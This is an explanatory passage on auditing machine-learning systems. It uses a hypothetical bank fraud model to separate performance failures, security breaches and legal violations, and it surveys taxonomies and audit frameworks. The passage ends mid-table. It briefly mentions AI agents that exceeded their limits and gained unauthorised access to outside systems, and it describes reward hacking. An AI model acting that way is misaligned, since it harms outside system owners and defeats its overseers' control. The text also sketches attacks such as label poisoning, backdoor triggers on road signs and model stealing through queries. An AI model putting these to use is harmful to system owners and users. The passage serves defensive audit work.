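# Auditing machine learning systems: telling performance failures from security breaches

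## What the audit has to tell apart

An audit of a machine learning system is a formal examination against stated criteria. Insiders or outsiders can carry it out, before or after something goes wrong. The system's behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, and the audit covers both the model and the software, data and tools around it. After an incident, the auditor has to work out what kind of event it was. The system may have done its job badly. Someone may have seen or changed something without authorization, or legitimate users may have lost access. Or the system may have broken the law by doing what its owners asked.

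A hypothetical bank uses a model to score how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, and refuses payments that score high. Every month an engineer retrains the model on recent payments, using customers' confirmed fraud reports as the labels (the right answers the model learns from). The model caught 80% of fraudulent payments through the spring, but only 60% in June.

One explanation is that the customers changed. In May the bank introduced instant transfers to phone numbers, people began to pay in new ways, and fraudsters followed them. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured something close to this on a public fraud dataset. He fitted an anomaly detector, which flags unusual payments without using fraud labels, to the earliest 60 per cent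 of the transactions, then used it unchanged to score the rest in four consecutive periods. Between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 input features had shifted in each period. The detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were right, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. Some of that fall may only reflect rarer fraud (4.32 per cent of payments at the start, 3.75 at the end), because F1 tends to drop with the fraud rate even when the detector is as good as before. A second model, trained on fraud labels, showed no statistically significant drop over the same periods. So evidence that customers changed does not by itself show that the change hurt the bank's model.

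Someone may also have tampered with the training data. Suppose a fraud ring obtains a clerk's login and marks a few thousand fraudulent payments as legitimate, and the June model learns to let such payments through. This is called poisoning, which means tampering with training data, or with documents a system retrieves, to change the system's behaviour. Banks and other operators often run drift detectors, tools that watch a stream of data or predictions and raise an alarm when it changes, but an alarm does not establish what caused the change. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, argued that the detectors of the time could not tell real drift from drift that an attacker had faked, because their designers assumed that any change came from the source of the data. One popular detector treats a rising error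 rate as a sign that real-world conditions have changed. The usual response is to replace the old model with one trained on the latest data, and if those data are poisoned, the new model learns from the tampered records. Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector meant to resist such attacks, but the problem remains. *Online AutoML* (2026), which reports poisoning experiments on models for networks of connected devices, found no clear overlap between the drift alarms and the samples whose labels the experimenters had flipped, and cautions against treating drift as conclusive proof of poisoning.

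The model may also be working exactly as specified, with no tampering and no bug to fix. Suppose the bank asked for a model that catches at least 75 per cent of fraud by value. The June model concentrates on large payments and catches 78 per cent, so it meets the target. The frauds it misses are small, and most of them hit customers in a few districts where most people belong to one ethnic minority. Suppose also that the law where the bank operates forbids such unequal protection.

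A fraud model can also make the opposite error and refuse good customers. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, constructed a synthetic example in which 30 per cent of transactions carry a marker, such as a geographic cluster, that is unrelated to fraud but is a proxy for a protected group. After retraining, the model begins to rely on that marker. They note, citing the fair-lending literature, that this can happen even when the protected characteristic is not an input.

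More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gaps between racial groups in a credit model's decisions changed as the input data drifted, although the model's architecture stayed the same. Some of the conditions, including a recession, were simulated, but the result is still a reason to keep investigating after finding that the customers changed.

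### The terms, applied to the bank

The auditor sorts these possibilities by comparing the event with written standards.

| Term | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written statement of what the system should do, how well, and under what conditions | On every payment type the bank offers, catch at least 75 per cent of fraud by value and refuse at most 1 per cent of legitimate payments |
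| Access policy | The written statement of who may read, change or use each part of the system | Two named engineers may edit the training labels; fraud analysts may read the scores |
| Performance failure | Behaviour that falls short of the specification | The June model catches 58 per cent of fraud by value |
| Causal factor | A condition without which the failure would not have happened, or would have been less likely or less severe | The new instant transfers; also the lack of a weekly check that would have exposed the fall sooner |
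| Confidentiality | Information reaches only those authorised to have it | A merchant who obtains other shops' payment records ends it |
| Integrity | Only authorised people change data, model and code | The ring ends it by relabelling fraud as legitimate |
| Availability | Authorised users can use the system when they need it | A flood of junk requests ends it, leaving payments without scores for an hour |
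| Breach | A loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether or not anyone intended it | Any of the three losses above, or an engineer without editing rights overwriting the labels by mistake |
| Attack | A deliberate attempt to cause a breach or to make unauthorised use of a system | The ring tries the stolen login, whether or not it works |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attack can exploit | The label table opens with a single password that several clerks share |
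| Violation | Conduct or an outcome that contravenes a law or a stated ethical standard | One ethnic group gets weaker protection where the law forbids it |

A performance failure is a mismatch with the specification, while a breach usually shows up as a mismatch with the access policy. A violation depends on a standard that the bank may not have written. Because these standards differ, one event can fall into several categories. The relabelled payments are a breach even if the June model still catches 76 per cent of fraud by value, and they are also a performance failure if that figure drops below 75. Researchers dispute the definitions, especially that of integrity.

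*SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how to govern machine learning, starts from computer security author Matt Bishop's definition of an audit as a formal examination that determines a chain of events and actors. For machine learning, it adds checking properties that the owner claims for the model, such as a lack of bias. The bank's auditor needs both parts, because tracing the chain of events can reveal the stolen login but not that a model nobody tampered with protects one group less well.

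### Why ordinary software makes this easier

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, contrasts two functions. The first computes tax deductions from a person's income and expenses, and its documentation points to the relevant part of the US tax code. If it returns a wrong figure, a developer can compare the code with the rule and, with luck, find the faulty line. The second transcribes audio files. Its documentation can state that purpose but can't specify the correct output for every recording. People use machine learning for this task because they don't know how to write such a specification.

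Fraud is like the recording in that no one at the bank can list the fraudulent payments in advance. The specification therefore has to state rates, which allow for individual errors. Some of those errors result from deliberate policy. Aldridge and Krawciw set the cost of a missed fraud at 1 and the cost of refusing a good payment at 0.1. If a payment has probability *p* of being fraud, letting it through costs *p* on average and refusing it costs 0.1 × (1 − *p*). Refusing it costs less only when *p* exceeds 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.091. A payment with a 5 per cent chance of fraud therefore goes through, although one in twenty such payments is fraudulent. When a customer complains about one of these frauds, the auditor will find no defect behind it.

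The number of missed frauds also varies by chance. Suppose the bank sees 100 frauds a week and the model, when working properly, misses each with probability 0.2. It then misses 20 in an average week, and 27 or more in about one week in eighteen. (This assumes the cases are independent. Real fraud comes in bursts, so the number would vary more.) Forty misses, as in June, would almost never happen by chance. The auditor can conclude from the count that something changed, but not what changed.

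A learned system's output also doesn't reliably show when an input is unlike the training data. Papernot's *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) traces this to an assumption behind almost all learning algorithms, that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data. His example is a medical insurer's model with three possible outputs: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of a patient who is merely short-sighted, the model must still pick one of the three. The bank's model will likewise score an instant transfer, a kind of payment absent from its training data, and the score will look like any other. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) lists an attack, unfamiliar inputs and data drift as possible causes of a spike in the error rate, and warns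 designers not to rely on the model to identify the spike.

Learned systems differ from ordinary software in degree. Kästner points out that complete formal specifications are rare for ordinary software too, and that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components. A learned system also contains plenty of ordinary code. If the bank's retraining script silently dropped a week of fraud reports, that is an ordinary bug, and someone can find it by reading the script.

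### What turns on the answer

The explanation the auditors choose determines who takes over. If customers have changed, the problem goes to the data scientists and the staff who run the payment service. If a login was stolen, the security team must shut it off, preserve the logs and find out what else the intruder touched. If some customers are less protected than others, lawyers and compliance staff need to be involved, and they may have had no part in the model's design.

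A wrong diagnosis can make the repair useless or harmful. Retraining on recent data is the natural remedy for distribution shift, and it helped somewhat in Ozechi's experiment. Retrained detectors scored 6.4 to 9.5 per cent higher on F1 than the unchanged one, though their scores also declined over time. Retraining on poisoned labels trains the same error into the model again. If the specification rewards only money saved, a retrained model can meet it and still miss small frauds, so the bank has to change the specification.

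The finding also affects whether the bank must tell customers, a regulator or the police, since these duties vary by jurisdiction and type of event. It can also affect who is liable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish the organisation that owns a model from the people who build it, collect its data, use it or attack it, and they discuss how evidence about a failure can point to one or another. For example, drift in the training data may point to the data collector, while a manipulated input may point to a user. They also say that guaranteeing a model's integrity, by which they mean correct outputs, does not guarantee fairness, so proving that a model is accurate does not show that the bank treated customers lawfully.

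### Where the distinction comes from

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before learned systems were common. Research on dependability, a computer system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, first focused on accidents such as hardware failures and programming mistakes. A joint committee on the field's basic terms formed in 1980, and a 1992 book of definitions added security and malicious faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the mature version, a single scheme that covers both accidents and attacks.

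The scheme is based on a causal chain. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an *error*, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a *failure*. A failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. At the bank, false labels would be the fault, the distorted model the error, and the missed fraud the failure. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never reach the output.

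Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises in development or in use, inside the system or outside it, and with or without a malicious objective. Each viewpoint has two options, which gives 256 combinations, and they consider 31 of these likely. In this scheme, an attack is a malicious external fault. It usually needs a vulnerability, which they define as an internal fault that lets an external one do harm. The vulnerability is typically a programmer's innocent mistake. They compare an intrusion to physical interference that gets in through missing shielding. On this view, an investigator who finds the attacker still has to explain the vulnerability, which may be an ordinary engineering error.

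Two other features of the scheme are relevant to the bank. Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as a partial specification, so departing from it counts as a security failure. They also allow for faults in the specification itself. A service can comply with its written description and still be unacceptable, and people may realise this only when they see the consequences. The bank's value target is close to this case. The scheme fits less well when a model that is working normally makes an ordinary mistake, because the output is wrong but has no obvious fault as its cause.

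Research on attacks against machine learning developed later, mostly within the security field. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. It reports more than 11,354 papers on the subject on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. It classifies attacks on predictive models mainly by whether the attacker targets availability, integrity or privacy (the field's usual word for confidentiality and related harms). It expressly excludes inaccuracy and other flaws that arise without an adversary. An auditor who used only this taxonomy at the bank would have detailed labels for the fraud ring but none for the instant transfers. In 2021, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had again considered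 both kinds of problem together, listing drift among a model's accidental failures and poisoning among those an adversary induces. They treated fairness as a separate risk that stems largely from how people collect and process the data.

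## Drawing the line between a failure and a breach

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) listed attacks and accidents together in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, two years before Chandrasekaran and colleagues did. They wanted to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers common names for what goes wrong, and they divided the failures by intent, meaning whether somebody was trying to make the system fail.

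Intent is one of at least four criteria in use. Security standards classify an event by which property the system lost. Safety engineers classify it by who needs protection from whom. Designers of AI reporting schemes separate flaws from vulnerabilities. The fraud ring with its stolen login is classified the same way under all four criteria, but some ordinary events are classified differently depending on which one is used.

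### Intent

Siva Kumar and colleagues call a failure intentional when an active adversary is trying to subvert the system, for example to make it misclassify something or to steal the algorithm. A failure is unintentional when the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They list eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones.

Seven of the eleven attacks need no more access than an ordinary user has. In a perturbation attack, the attacker alters the query, for instance by adding noise to an X-ray so that the model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. The list has a separate entry for physical versions of this attack, such as sunglasses whose pattern defeats face recognition. It also includes poisoning. In one cited experiment, malicious samples making up 8 per cent of a medical dataset changed the recommended dose of the drug warfarin by about 75 per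 cent for half the patients.

Three entries cover ways of extracting information through queries. Model inversion recovers private features from the training data, membership inference reveals whether a given record was in that data, and model stealing rebuilds the model itself. Researchers needed 1,150 queries and less than ten minutes to copy a credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML. In reprogramming, a crafted query makes a model perform a task its owner never offered.

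The other four involve misuse of access in the conventional sense. A company that trains models for others can recover a customer's private data, or build a backdoor into the model, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An outsider can tamper with a shared model before others download it, or exploit an ordinary bug in a software library the system depends on.

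Two of the unintentional failures, reward hacking and side effects, concern systems that learn by trial and error from a reward. In reward hacking, the system earns the stated reward without doing what its designers wanted. Side effects are damage the system does while pursuing its goal, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. The example given for distribution shift is an experiment in which agents trained to avoid lava in a simulation failed after testers moved the lava slightly. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Common corruption covers fog, noise and changes in brightness in images. The sixth failure, incomplete testing, occurs when developers never try the system in realistic conditions. The accompanying argument is that wind is more likely to knock down a stop sign than an attacker is to tamper with one.

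Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether each attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, but they list "safety of the system" for every unintentional failure. None of their six categories of unintentional failure covers a chatbot that recites a stranger's phone number, which is a loss of confidentiality with no adversary involved. Nor do any of them cover the bank engineer who overwrites the labels by mistake.

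Microsoft built the scheme into its development process, and its engineers use it to identify threats before they deploy a system. It suits that purpose because an engineer can assume an adversary and ask what she might do. After an event, an auditor has to find out what somebody wanted, which is often the last thing to become clear. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations, illustrates the difficulty. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify it as poisoning, an intentional failure. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses Tay as an example of a grey area in which casual users feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

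### The property lost, and the trouble with integrity

An auditor can classify an incident by what the system lost, regardless of motive. By this criterion, the chatbot's disclosure is a breach of confidentiality and the engineer's slip is a breach of integrity. The evidence is also easier to get than evidence of motive, because the auditor mostly needs logs and an access policy.

This works fairly well for confidentiality and availability, since the main definitions of both depend on who has authorisation, but some borderline cases are disputed. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance based on the scheme, classifies membership inference as "a privacy issue, not a security issue", because the attacker learns that a record was in the training data without seeing the record. The original scheme classifies the same attack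 as a loss of confidentiality, although Siva Kumar co-wrote both documents.

Integrity is much harder to define. ISO/IEC 27000, an international standard for information security, defines it as the "property of accuracy and completeness". Siva Kumar and colleagues define it as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Qi and colleagues combine the two ideas, saying that a system has integrity when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation.

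If integrity means accuracy, the 20 or so frauds that a sound model misses each week in the invented bank example are all breaches, and the term no longer distinguishes breaches from ordinary errors. None of them are breaches if integrity means that only authorised people make changes. The accuracy definition suits stored records. If a ledger shows a payment of 100 when the customer paid 1,000, the record is wrong and somebody should find out why. The definition suits predictions less well, because a model's specification allows for some errors.

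The authorised-change definition also has a weakness, because it does not clearly cover changes to inputs. Someone who adds noise to an X-ray has not touched the training data, the model or the code. Siva Kumar and colleagues still classify perturbation as a compromise of integrity, while noting that it involves no violation of access. This classification is hard to reconcile with their own definition. Marshall and colleagues avoid the problem by calling perturbation a breach of *input* integrity, but that helps only if somebody has decided who may alter an input. If a hospital's access policy forbids editing a scan between the scanner and the model, noise added on the way is a breach even on the narrow definition. But a sender who doctors an image before submitting it commits no breach if no rule forbids this, even though the sender has deliberately caused a wrong diagnosis.

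Poisoning raises the same difficulty. The fraud ring could have opened ordinary accounts and reported honest payments as fraud through the customer form, corrupting the labels without stealing anything. The bank can write a rule that customers may file only reports they believe to be true, but then the auditor has to establish what a customer believed, which is again a question of intent.

### A definition without an attacker

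Intent returns in a similar way in the work of Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. Their definition of an AI security incident has two conditions. An event must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. It must also lead to harm, which can be:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
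- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Nothing here requires an attacker. If a power fault took a hospital's triage model offline and patients came to harm, the event would qualify.

Bieringer and colleagues take their definition of integrity from ISO/IEC 27000. Under that definition and their definition of a security incident, an ordinary missed fraud counts as a security incident, because the output was inaccurate and a customer lost money. The notes on their reporting form support this reading, giving a wrong result or a bias as examples of lost integrity. But the form also has a field for malicious intent, which is meant to confirm that an event qualifies. One sample answer is "no", for a user who got a wrong output because they did not know that the system's training had left out a certain disease. Elsewhere, Bieringer and colleagues say that by AI security incidents they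 mean those "caused by attacks", and they treat ethical incidents separately because those have no attacker.

The intent field seems to be there to exclude ordinary mistakes, which a narrower definition of integrity would already have excluded. Two careful auditors could disagree about the hospital if one applied the definition as written and the other followed the form.

An AI security incident also requires harm. Suppose the bank discovers the false labels the day before it retrains the model. Integrity has been violated, but nobody has lost money, so there has been no AI security incident. Bieringer and colleagues also quote a general cybersecurity definition that covers anything which "actually or potentially jeopardizes" the three properties, and the false labels already meet that definition. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a study of incidents involving AI agents (systems that pursue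 goals over many steps with little supervision), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out that the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also depends on harm, so it doesn't cover a compromised agent that has hurt nobody. The broader cybersecurity definition is more useful to an auditor because the intruder had the same access before retraining as after it.

### Who needs protection from whom

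*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, such as people, property or the natural environment, while security means preventing the surroundings from harming the system. Qi and colleagues use nearly the same distinction, and Pustozerova and colleagues cite both works for it.

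The wording differs on the source of the threat, which affects real cases. Qi and colleagues attribute the threat to malicious outsiders, while Khlaaf refers to agents *or conditions* that are often adversarial, which leaves room for some that are not. A rush of genuine customers is a condition that harms the system, so an overload can be a security matter under Khlaaf's wording but hardly under Qi's. Taken literally, Khlaaf's wording would also cover snow on a camera lens, which is probably broader than anyone wants.

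The direction of harm helps decide whose losses to count, but it often fails to place an event in a single category. Qi and colleagues describe a common chain that starts as a security failure, when an attacker compromises some property of the system, and ends as a safety failure, when the system behaves abnormally and people get hurt.

An agent's safety failure can also cause a breach of another system. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An auditor of the agent would class this as a safety failure, because the agent did the harm, while the owner of the outside system would class it as a breach. An auditor who reports a breach therefore has to say which system was breached.

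### Flaw or vulnerability

People who find problems in software usually report them through coordinated disclosure, which gives the vendor time to fix them before they become public. Much of this work relies on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue managed by the MITRE Corporation. To count as a vulnerability in CVE, a problem must result from a weakness that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability.

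In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue that many serious problems with AI, including bias, don't meet that test. They propose a second category, the flaw, which is any unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent here means the makers' stated purpose, not an attacker's motive. The auditor finds that purpose in the model card, a document describing what the model is for and its limits.

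One of their sample statements, for a program that detects malicious software, specifies a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 machines. One missed virus is consistent with those rates. If the program missed 15 per cent (an invented figure) of the malicious files in a fair sample from one of these customers, that would be a flaw. Similarly, Cattell and colleagues say that a report of one email misclassified by a spam filter is of little use, but a recipe for getting any email past the filter is valuable. They also allow for errors so bad that a developer cannot accept even one.

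The weakness of this approach is that the vendor writes the card. Cattell and colleagues note that the card for Mistral's model, which Mistral intended as a base for other systems, is too sparse to support their process. They propose adding an independent panel to settle disputes and extending a card's scope when many people adopt a use the vendor didn't list. Until something like that exists, an auditor would do better to apply the word "flaw" to any undesired behaviour worth reporting, so that a problem still counts when the card is too sparse to cover it.

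*Building Trust* (2024) proposes that a neutral body give safety hazards catalogue numbers, separate from the CVE numbers used for security vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (2026) finds that the existing disclosure system still lacks precedents for many machine learning cases.

Vendors already apply a rough version of the distinction. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third had no reporting channel, and only 48 mentioned AI problems explicitly. Those policies accepted reports in 29 of 32 mentions of weaknesses described in terms of a security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They accepted reports in 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and 1 of 7 mentions of hallucinations (fabricated answers).

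Some of the vendors' reasons for turning reports away are about security. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and Amazon sees "no clear application security impact" in problems such as hallucination. Other reasons are practical, for instance that nobody can reproduce the behaviour reliably or fix it directly. So when a vendor rejects a report, the auditor shouldn't conclude that the system is sound.

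### The same events under all four criteria

The table applies the criteria to four events. "Accuracy" and "authorised change" are the two meanings of integrity.

| Event | Intent | Property lost | Who needs protection | Flaw or vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot repeats private training data unprompted | Unintentional, though no entry in the 2019 scheme fits | Confidentiality: a breach | The people in the data, from the system: safety, overlapping with security | A flaw, unless the card allows it; also a vulnerability if someone can provoke it |
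| Snow makes a car misread a sign | Unintentional: common corruption | Accuracy: a breach. Authorised change: none | Road users, from the car: safety | A flaw if the card promises operation in snow and the error rate exceeds what it states |
| A planted sticker makes a car misread a sign | Intentional: physical adversarial example | Accuracy: a breach. Authorised change: none, unless the sticker triggers a backdoor | The car, from the attacker, and then road users, from the car: both | A flaw, unless the card excludes such tricks; a vulnerability only if misreading counts as lost integrity |
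| Legitimate demand brings a service down | Unintentional, with no entry that fits | Availability: a breach | The service, from a crowd: security for Khlaaf, not for Qi and colleagues | Not a flaw in the model; a vulnerability if an attacker could cause the same overload |

Sorting by intent and sorting by the security property lost disagree most clearly on the chatbot and the overloaded service. Both are breaches if judged by the property lost, but neither has an attacker. An auditor who sorts by intent would treat them as accidents, and might never report the chatbot's disclosure to the people who handle leaks of personal data. An auditor who sorts by property would report it to them at once, but would also send them the overload, which may need only more servers.

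Snow and the sticker show the opposite problem. Both may cause the same error in the car, and under either meaning of integrity, both events are breaches or neither is. Only intent and direction separate them. That difference matters because a person with stickers, unlike snow, might adapt when engineers improve the model.

Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a street-sign classifier in which researchers had planted a backdoor, so that it mistook stop signs for speed limit signs only when a special sticker was present. An auditor could not tell from a photograph of the sign whether the sticker had caused an unaltered model to misread it or had triggered a backdoor. If there was a backdoor, somebody had tampered with the training, which is a breach of integrity on any definition.

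Each criterion requires different evidence. Judging intent requires knowing a person's aims, and Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove even what caused a model's behaviour, let alone who caused it. Identifying the property lost requires a clear access policy and a settled meaning of integrity. Determining direction requires tracing the harm to the people affected. Calling something a flaw in Cattell's sense requires a decent model card and usually enough cases to rule out ordinary error.

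Of the four criteria, the property lost is the best for a first classification, provided that integrity is counted as lost only when a change is unauthorised. An auditor can often apply this criterion before anyone knows who was involved, and it avoids recording everyday mispredictions as breaches. If a sticker on a sign causes an untampered model to misclassify it, that is a performance failure if the specification covers such signs. It is also an attack if whoever placed the sticker was attempting a breach or an unauthorised use of the system. Intent deserves a separate entry in the file, which the auditor can leave blank until there is evidence.

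### One investigation or two

Qi and colleagues want anyone who manages AI risk to cover both safety and security, but to name them separately. They argue for covering both partly because an attack can lead to injury, and partly because people have neglected one when they assumed the other included it. American medical device makers already worked under a risk framework for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five referring to attacks on AI.

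Their case for separate names is partly mathematical. Let *L*(*x*) be the loss on an input *x*, and *δ* a change that an attacker can make to *x*. Safety work, which aims to reduce accidents, tries to minimise the average of *L*(*x*) over the situations a system is likely to meet. Security work, which defends against attackers, tries to minimise the average of the largest *L*(*x* + *δ*) that any permitted *δ* can produce.

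A low error rate in ordinary use is decent evidence of safety but poor evidence of security, because an attacker can deliberately create the rare conditions that cause errors. Suppose a rare pattern of shadow makes a car misread one sign in a million, and a fleet passes two million signs a day (invented figures). Chance alone produces about two misreadings a day, but an attacker who learns the pattern can cause a misreading every time at a junction they choose.

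The reverse mistake is to dismiss a safety measure because an attacker can defeat it. Qi and colleagues cite research in which a defence for image classifiers still gave substantial protection against ordinary corruptions such as noise, even though attackers had already bypassed it. The distinction between a failure and a breach also affects liability. They suggest that in the United States, a company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model does, but that users breaking through safeguards that followed best practice might sever the legal link between the company and the harm. Because an owner may therefore benefit from describing a failure as an attack, the auditor has reason to ask for proof.

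Khlaaf agrees that the two aims differ, but would include security threats in a safety assessment by treating each as one more hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm. Threat modelling, the standard security method, starts from what outsiders might do to a system, so it is a poor way to find harms that the system does to others. At the bank, it would find the shared password but miss the weaker protection of one ethnic group. Khlaaf also objects to using security severity scores for this purpose, because they are subjective and rate individual vulnerabilities, not the design as a whole. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced a practice combining safety and security methods.

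Nesting security within safety is logical, but the medical device example shows a risk. A safety framework could have covered security there, yet regulators still had to ask for it explicitly. An auditor who adopts Khlaaf's structure should therefore assign separate staff to security and report its findings separately. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit catalogue, takes a similar approach. It puts safety and security under one heading, with separate risk areas for functional safety and for integrity and availability.

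Khlaaf also wants the analysis to include harm that a system does while meeting its specification, as the bank's model might. The example is a self-driving car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that specification and still cut in on someone, so the engineers add a safety requirement that it not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a stated limit.

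## Setting the scope with existing audit frameworks

The bank's auditor can now set the scope of the audit by writing down what to check, against which standard, and who should check it. The audit needs three sets of criteria: one from the specification, one from the access policy, and one from the law and the bank's stated ethical commitments.

A statistician can test the rates in the specification. The bank promised to refuse at most 1 per cent of legitimate payments, so the statistician runs 1,000 payments that customers have confirmed as genuine through the June model and counts the refusals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the model meets its target and decides beforehand how much risk of a false accusation to accept. If the true refusal rate is exactly 1 per cent, the model will refuse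 16 or more of the 1,000 payments slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk would therefore report a failure only at 16 or more refusals. This test needs only black-box access, which means submitting inputs and seeing outputs, and which Cen and Alur recommend as the minimum for any audit.

To audit the access policy, a security specialist needs the list of accounts and their permissions, the logs, and the history of changes to data, model and code. Test payments cannot show who edited the label table, however many are run. The specialist may also try to break in.

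A lawyer or compliance officer should examine the third set with a statistician's help, because finding unequal protection requires comparing fraud losses across groups of customers. Checking a system against the statute that authorises it is not always enough. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) cites the case of SyRI, a system Dutch authorities used to detect fraud. In February 2020 a court ruled that the legislation governing SyRI infringed citizens' privacy rights, so an auditor who had checked the system only against that legislation could have passed it.

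If one of the documents doesn't exist, the auditor can draft criteria, but an auditor who picks a pass mark after seeing the June figures can produce whichever finding they like. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors set their questions, measures and success criteria before they know the results. The audit report should also say that the auditor wrote the criteria, because failing to meet them doesn't break any commitment the bank made.

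### How the published frameworks divide the work

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) presents an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before a product launches. The audit's criteria are the company's declared AI principles, such as privacy and non-discrimination. The auditors clarify what the system is for and whom it might harm, then map who is building it and how its parts fit together. They collect the required documents, test the system, and compare the results with the principles. From the mapping stage on, they maintain a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences. In one invented example, a photo booth takes a picture when it detects a smile, and the analysis identifies customers the booth would exclude, such as autistic people who express emotion differently.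 Raji and colleagues want this work governed separately from the ordinary quality assurance that checks reliability.

Government auditors started from the kinds of audit they already knew how to do. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a white paper on machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. They based it partly on pilot audits, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the Bundesrechnungshof, the German office. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom's summary of the white paper, explains that such an audit will usually be a performance audit or a compliance audit, with parts of an IT audit added because models sit inside larger computer systems. "Performance" here means whether a public programme achieves its aims at reasonable cost, so a performance audit could criticise a model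 that meets its specification perfectly but serves no purpose.

Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, combined the white paper with a Dutch framework to make a list of questions, which it applied to four AI systems and published in *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* (2024). The UK National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* presents a newer catalogue, which the five offices produced with Brazil's audit office. The catalogue covers development, change control and the monitoring of live systems.

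Two other widely used documents concern how an organisation manages its risks. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its "measure" function has separate entries for reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate, so it doesn't give auditors a pass mark. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certifying bodies, including the competence of their auditors. A certificate would be evidence that the bank has a process for noticing and correcting a poor fraud model, but not that the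 model catches 75 per cent of fraud.

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) adapts the three phases of a conventional IT audit (planning, fieldwork and reporting) to machine learning systems. The auditor first maps the system onto a lifecycle with four parts (formulation, data, model and deployment) and chooses which steps to examine. The auditor then takes the questions for those steps from a European Commission checklist for trustworthy AI.

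Brundage and colleagues propose outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI, covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. They also define four levels of assurance, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's result. An audit at the lowest level usually takes a few weeks, relies heavily on the company's own statements, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the next level takes months, checks documents against actual practice, and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors at these two levels may find mistakes but are unlikely to find deliberate deception. So if the bank's auditor suspects that an insider changed the labels and is hiding it, a quick audit that finds nothing is weak evidence against that suspicion.

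| Framework | Performance and security | Causes or results | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Quality assurance handles reliability; the ethics audit includes attack-style tests but no check of an access policy | Foreseeable failures, before launch | Secondary to the company's own principles |
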